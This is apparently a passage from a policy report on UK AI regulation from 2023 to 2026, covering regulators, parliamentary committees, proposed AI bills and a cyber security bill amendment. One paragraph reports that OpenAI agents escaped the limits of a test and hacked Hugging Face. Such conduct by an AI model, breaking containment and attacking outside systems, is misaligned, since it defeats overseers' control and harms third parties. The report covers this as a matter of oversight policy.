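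Even so, Ofcom describes itself as having a "bias against intervention" and looks for the least intrusive method that will work. Its powers are also limited. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, told the committee that Parliament had deliberately left legal but harmful content out of the Online Safety Act, except where it harms children. Ofcom therefore cannot use the act against misinformation as such, whether or not AI produced it.

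The ICO followed its 2024 update with an AI and biometrics strategy in June 2025 and the investigation of automated recruitment that ended in January 2026. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) said it would spend the following year developing a code of practice on AI and guidance on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision). Companies have had to manage without this guidance on how data protection law applies to AI agents, which are already on sale.

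DAC Beachcroft reports that the MHRA launched the AI Airlock, a project to identify and address the difficulties of regulating AI as a medical device. The FCA mostly planned to gather evidence in the year after its update. Its plans included a third survey of machine learning with the Bank of England and an event where specialists could use the FCA's trading data to test AI tools for detecting market abuse.

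The EHRC eventually published guidance, though not on the principles. By March 2025 it had produced a ten-step guide to considering equality in policymaking and six case studies on how councils can meet their equality duty when they buy or use AI (Ali-Adib (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*). The EHRC said it wanted to help public bodies use AI responsibly while complying with equality and data protection law. Little of the guidance was written for private recruiters. The EHRC had also planned to work with police forces on facial recognition and to support a legal challenge to the technology's use in a workplace.

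The principles may have influenced some of these choices. Ofcom, for example, said in 2024 that it would use them to assess AI risks. But regulators could have done everything described here without the white paper, because their powers came from the Online Safety Act, data protection law, medical device regulations and the Equality Act.

### The team at the centre

DSIT recruited people with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to assess risks across sectors, as part of the central team promised in the white paper. By March 2024, Ofcom was working with this group, called the Central AI Risk Function. The table lists DSIT's main administrative promises for 2024 and how far each had got by that spring.

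| Promise | Due in 2024 | Position between February and May |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee of officials and regulators | Spring | Officials still called it a proposal on 1 May |
| Register of AI risks across the economy | Consultation from spring | DSIT had recruited the risk team |
| Plan for monitoring and evaluating the framework | Consultation from spring | DSIT was developing the plan |
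| Fuller guidance on the principles | Summer | The first version was out |
| AI and Digital Hub | Spring | The regulators running it had published the entry criteria |
| AI Management Essentials, a minimum standard of good practice for companies selling AI | End of year | DSIT had announced the scheme |

Of these, the evaluation plan mattered most for the decision on a legal duty. Without agreed measures, a regulator's update could show what the regulator had done but not whether people were any safer.

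The four regulators in the DRCF ran the hub as a pilot, with a first term ending in April 2025 (RPC's *Part 1*). Innovators could send in a question and get informal advice from several regulators at once. The question had to concern an innovative use of AI or digital technology, offer some public benefit and involve at least two of the four regulators (Burges Salmon's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*). One user told the DRCF that the advice had sped up its investment process, and another said it had put more resources into the UK as a result. The DRCF chose these testimonials itself, so they show that the hub helped some users but not how many.

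The entry rules also excluded a case the government had used to explain the framework. A company selling recruitment software needs to know about data protection (the ICO's remit) and discrimination (the EHRC's). The EHRC does not belong to the DRCF, so a question about those two subjects alone would have involved only one member, too few to qualify.

The DRCF then turned to a digital library to bring together the four regulators' material. In September 2025 it received £800,000 for this from the AI Capability Fund of the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body (DRCF (2025)). A library can serve far more firms than an advice desk, but it is less likely to settle a new question.

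Later evidence suggests that wider coordination has been poor. The regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 asked for a coordinating body, though not a single AI regulator. Two years earlier, DSIT had said it was setting up a central function to do much of that work. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" and that the resulting gaps would leave some people without redress.

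### A different request in 2026

In January 2026 ministers asked regulators for AI plans again. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (DSIT and Department for Business and Trade, 2026) lists 19 recipients. Nine of them, including the Civil Aviation Authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Environment Agency, had not been on the 2024 list. Ofcom, the EHRC and the nuclear regulator, which had all replied in 2024, are not on the 2026 list.

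The requests to regulators had also changed. Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asked for plans by May that might include guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that can handle products updated after approval, access to anonymised or synthetic data, and sandboxes where uncertainty was holding firms back. They did not mention the five principles or ask regulators, as ministers had in 2024, to analyse the risks in their sectors and compare their skills with what they needed. They did say that adoption depended on public confidence in AI's safety.

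The new request is stronger in one respect. The 2024 updates were a one-off, but the 19 regulators must now report every year, with "transparent metrics" and lessons learned. The reports are about how far each regulator's approach has enabled innovation and growth.

The Bank of England's Breeden and Woods (2026) replied on 1 April that safe AI innovation had been a focus of theirs for several years, and the ICO replied at the end of May. Ofcom published a new plan in June in response to the government's wider request for regulators to show how they support growth. In 2024 Ofcom had compared its work with the government's five principles, but the 2026 plan applies Ofcom's own regulatory principles to AI.

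## Can existing regulators cover the risks without new law?

Four months after the white paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute set three tests for it in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). The tests were coverage (whether the principles would apply across the whole economy), capability (whether regulators would have the powers and resources to act on them) and urgency (whether the scheme would arrive before bad practices had become hard to undo). The institute did not oppose the government's basic design, and had itself recommended central functions to support regulators. Most of its 18 recommendations were for things it thought the design needed in order to work, and several would require an act of Parliament.

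### Uneven protection

The institute asked the law firm AWO to study three hypothetical cases in which AI harms someone. AWO assumed that the government would carry out its plan and that Parliament would pass a data protection bill it was then considering.

| Question | Software that manages workers' shifts | Biometric analysis in a mortgage application | Benefits advice chatbot run by a government department |
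|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation consider legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Does the person have a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

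The mortgage applicant is best protected because the FCA concentrates on one sector and has strong powers, and because the financial ombudsman is free to use. The shift worker has to rely on the ICO and the EHRC. If neither acts, she can bring a civil claim over her data or go to an employment tribunal, but the tribunal can help only if she has the right employment status or a characteristic that equality law protects. Neither route covers a general worsening of her working conditions.

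These ratings are the judgment of one law firm, commissioned by an institute that wanted more regulation. But the firm's reasons are easy to check, and they match what the regulators later told Parliament about their own limits. The institute identified similar gaps in recruitment, tax and benefits administration, parts of education and policing, and private businesses such as shops, which have no regulator of their own.

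The best reply is that general law already applies in all these places. A shop has to obey the Equality Act and data protection law just as a bank does, and regulators told MPs and peers in 2026 that the law on AI discrimination was largely in place. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is unregulated in Britain, but a weaker one to AWO's objection that it is "not realistic" to expect the ICO and the EHRC to enforce those laws thoroughly enough.

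The institute proposed a pilot AI ombudsman for people with no formal way to settle a dispute over AI, and perhaps a backstop regulator for sectors that had none. It also wanted the government to publish a single statement of people's rights when they deal with AI. Neither proposal would have required an AI act on the European model.

Giving regulators more powers may not solve the problem, because they may still be slow to use them. The same would be true of a new AI regulator. AWO had rated finance the best protected of the three sectors, but in January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the government, the FCA and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI to consumers and the financial system, according to the law firm BLG in *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

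### The duty that never came

The institute's second objection was that if the principles conflicted with duties Parliament had already imposed, regulators might have to neglect or even ignore them. It also pointed out that regulators' powers differ. A regulator cannot audit an AI system without access to its code and data, and not every regulator can demand them. Education regulators, for example, cannot force organisations in their field to publish particular data.

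The Ada Lovelace Institute considered the duty ministers were considering weak, since a regulator could satisfy it without acting. It therefore wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set measures and publish data that outsiders could use to check it. It also asked ministers to consider giving all regulators a common set of AI powers, including some over developers.

Thirteen regulators published plans in 2024 without a statutory duty to have due regard to the white paper's principles, and ministers could cite this as evidence that the duty is unnecessary. But the plans do not show what a regulator would do if the principles conflicted with its existing legal duties. Neither the Conservative government nor its Labour successor introduced the duty or published the evaluation that was supposed to show whether regulators needed it.

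In November 2023, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill, without government sponsorship. It would have written principles much like the white paper's into law, required businesses using AI to appoint a responsible officer, and created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in regulation. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election came before the Commons could debate it. He introduced a second version in March 2025, which did not become law either. In a Lords debate he secured on the subject in June 2026, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, began her reply with AI's "transformative potential" for science, public services and growth (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

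### Looser rules on automated decisions

Because the white paper relied on existing law, any weakening of that law would also weaken the scheme. The institute anticipated this in 2023. For many significant decisions, the government's data bill would have replaced the restriction on solely automated processing with a requirement for safeguards, which the institute considered weaker protection.

That bill fell at the 2024 election, but Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change. An organisation can now generally let software make a significant decision about someone if it tells them about the decision and lets them give their side, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

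If recruitment software rejects an applicant, she can no longer object solely because no person was involved, unless the software used sensitive data. She can insist on a human review, which may be more useful than a ban with exceptions. But an employer that does not realise it is making automated decisions will not offer her a review.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, wanted Parliament to strengthen these rules. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee explains that having a "human in the loop" does not make that person's involvement meaningful. Someone who approves every recommendation the software makes offers no real protection, but an employer may be tempted to treat that approval as enough to take the decision outside the rules.

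### The case for waiting

The institute's third objection was that the framework might come too late. The government expected to have a first version running by mid-2024 and would need longer to evaluate it. The institute accepted that this would normally be a reasonable schedule. It thought AI was different because companies were quickly building foundation models into search engines, office software and other products, which could spread existing harms before the framework was ready. It wanted ministers to set aside parliamentary time at once and make the developers of these models report to the government.

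Businesses and their supporters gave several reasons not to introduce a general AI law. They argued that AI rules can become outdated quickly or catch low-risk products. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) and the government make the same argument. Banks, hospitals and employers already have obligations on privacy, discrimination and safety, so a general AI law could make them prove the same thing twice. A developer that sells one system in many countries also has to pay to comply with each country's different rules.

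Another argument, made by Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, is that troublesome rules could reduce Britain's access to AI models. Britain depends on models from the United States and China, and developers may release their best ones in Britain late or not at all. British firms would then lose ground to competitors, and the people defending British computer systems would lack the tools that attackers elsewhere were using. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

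Those figures only partly support the argument. Britain had no AI act when developers held back that 7%, so the delays were due to existing law or commercial reasons. The EU has an AI Act and several other laws aimed at large technology companies, and its figure is four percentage points higher. That difference looks modest, but the count gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, and going without the best model for a few months could be a serious disadvantage.

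Even a small delay in adopting AI would also cost Britain a lot of growth if OECD estimates are right. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee calculates that the upper figure is worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year.

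The committee used the same numbers to argue for regulation, because it thought people would not adopt AI they did not trust. The institute had some evidence for this from a nationally representative survey in which 62% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. But people often use products they say they are uneasy about, and neither source shows that a law would increase adoption.

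In 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that a narrow focus on the safety of large language models threatened to stifle British innovation, as Tech Monitor reported. But the committee also wanted common auditing methods, a legal review of liability, and powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

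Delay also causes problems for businesses. In January 2026 a peer complained that the government had promised binding rules and then stalled, leaving companies "in a state of flux" as they prepared for measures that might be heavy-handed (Parallel Parliament (2026)). OpenAI supports binding British requirements for the few organisations that build the most capable models. Such rules would be easier for a large company to meet than for a new competitor, but OpenAI's support shows that the industry is not united against legislation.

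The effect on investment also depends on whom a law binds. The institute observed that Britain's strength is mostly in products and services built on other companies' models, and that the developers of those models can pass legal risk on to the smaller firms that use them. A law that made developers share the liability might therefore help much of the British industry. Concern about investment is a stronger argument against a law like the EU's, which places duties on many businesses, than against one aimed at a few developers.

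### What the committees found in 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025, held ten oral evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. It heard about systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and others that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. In September 2026 it called the law "patchy and confused" and asked for an AI bill.

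Its reasoning begins where DSIT's had in 2024, with laws that mostly bind the user of an AI system and not the developer, which is often better placed to prevent harm. The committee added that developers are largely free to pass liability on to their customers, and that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a dangerous one from coming out. (That is too sweeping for medical devices, which have to meet legal standards before anyone may sell them.)

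The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a law with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Companies at every stage of the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence in proportion to their role and the gravity of the risk. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance. Parliament would ban uses incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on the details. The committee suggested subliminal techniques and some uses of profiling and biometric data as candidates for a ban. Its 20 recommendations include a ban on systems that infer people's emotions (Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

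A single statutory body would oversee all this, take complaints, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The regulators who gave evidence had asked only for a body to coordinate them. They had a reason to protect their own remits, but a new regulator with its own codes and sanctions would in fact overlap with the ICO on data and the FCA on finance. An act would have to specify which regulator led in each case.

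The committee has better evidence for the gaps than for this remedy. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose". If so, Britain has no proven model to copy, yet the proposed mix of bans, risk levels and prior approval looks a lot like the EU's approach.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked mainly at the developers of the most capable models. Its inquiry began on 13 October with testimony from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, as the committee recorded in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It agreed its report four weeks later, drawing on earlier hearings as well. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps:

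1. no definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable;
2. no legal power for the government to get access to models;
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release;
5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
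8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The FCA and the ICO could each help with redress in their own fields. But most items on the list concern what happens before a model is put to a particular use, and the white paper divided work between regulators by how AI is used. So better funding or a stronger duty to have regard to the principles would not have closed these gaps.

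The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) comes closest to filling the gaps left by existing regulators. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, and in October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But companies give it access voluntarily, so officials have to negotiate, which a regulator with a legal right of access would not need to do. In the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the minister for AI reported that officials had spent recent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026).

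In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

The business committee thought one statute would not be enough and suggested combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also admitted that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, largely beyond the reach of British law, which would seriously limit anything Britain does alone. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but they would do little about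 models people had already downloaded.

### From a manifesto promise to a cyber security clause

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for Parliament, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. No such bill had appeared when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. By then a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had taken over from DSIT, and Burnham gave Narayan a place at Cabinet meetings.

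The new government sounded more open to legislation. In September a spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", Business Quarter reported, but announced no bill. Peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

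Ministers then turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could cover AI cyber attacks and loss of control, for instance by having organisations identify and report near misses. A week later the government tabled an amendment, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

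According to Smith, the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The clause would apply to AI companies through their customers, so if an energy company used an AI model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as a critical supplier. Smith objected that ministers had introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine them.

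This clause would give the government some of the access and testing powers that the business committee found missing, and do so faster than a separate bill could. But ministers would settle much of the detail later, in regulations that get less scrutiny than an act. The clause also would not help a worker or job applicant whom an algorithm had treated unfairly, because it concerns the security of essential services.

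The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners criticised the government's "continued failure" to regulate. The government published the reply on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On protecting individuals, ministers were therefore still defending the 2023 approach.

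Burnham appeared on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. He said the cyber security bill, which had still not become law, offered ways to add requirements but did not fully deal with the wider problem. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

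Burnham's plan is a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree at a summit in November 2027, during Britain's presidency. It would cover human oversight, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and the use of AI for beneficial purposes. Most of the leading developers are foreign, which is a good reason to seek common rules. But a G20 agreement would not bind companies by itself, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that international agreements were unlikely to work without strong domestic law behind them. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. In early December, Business Quarter reported that he had set no timetable for a British AI bill.
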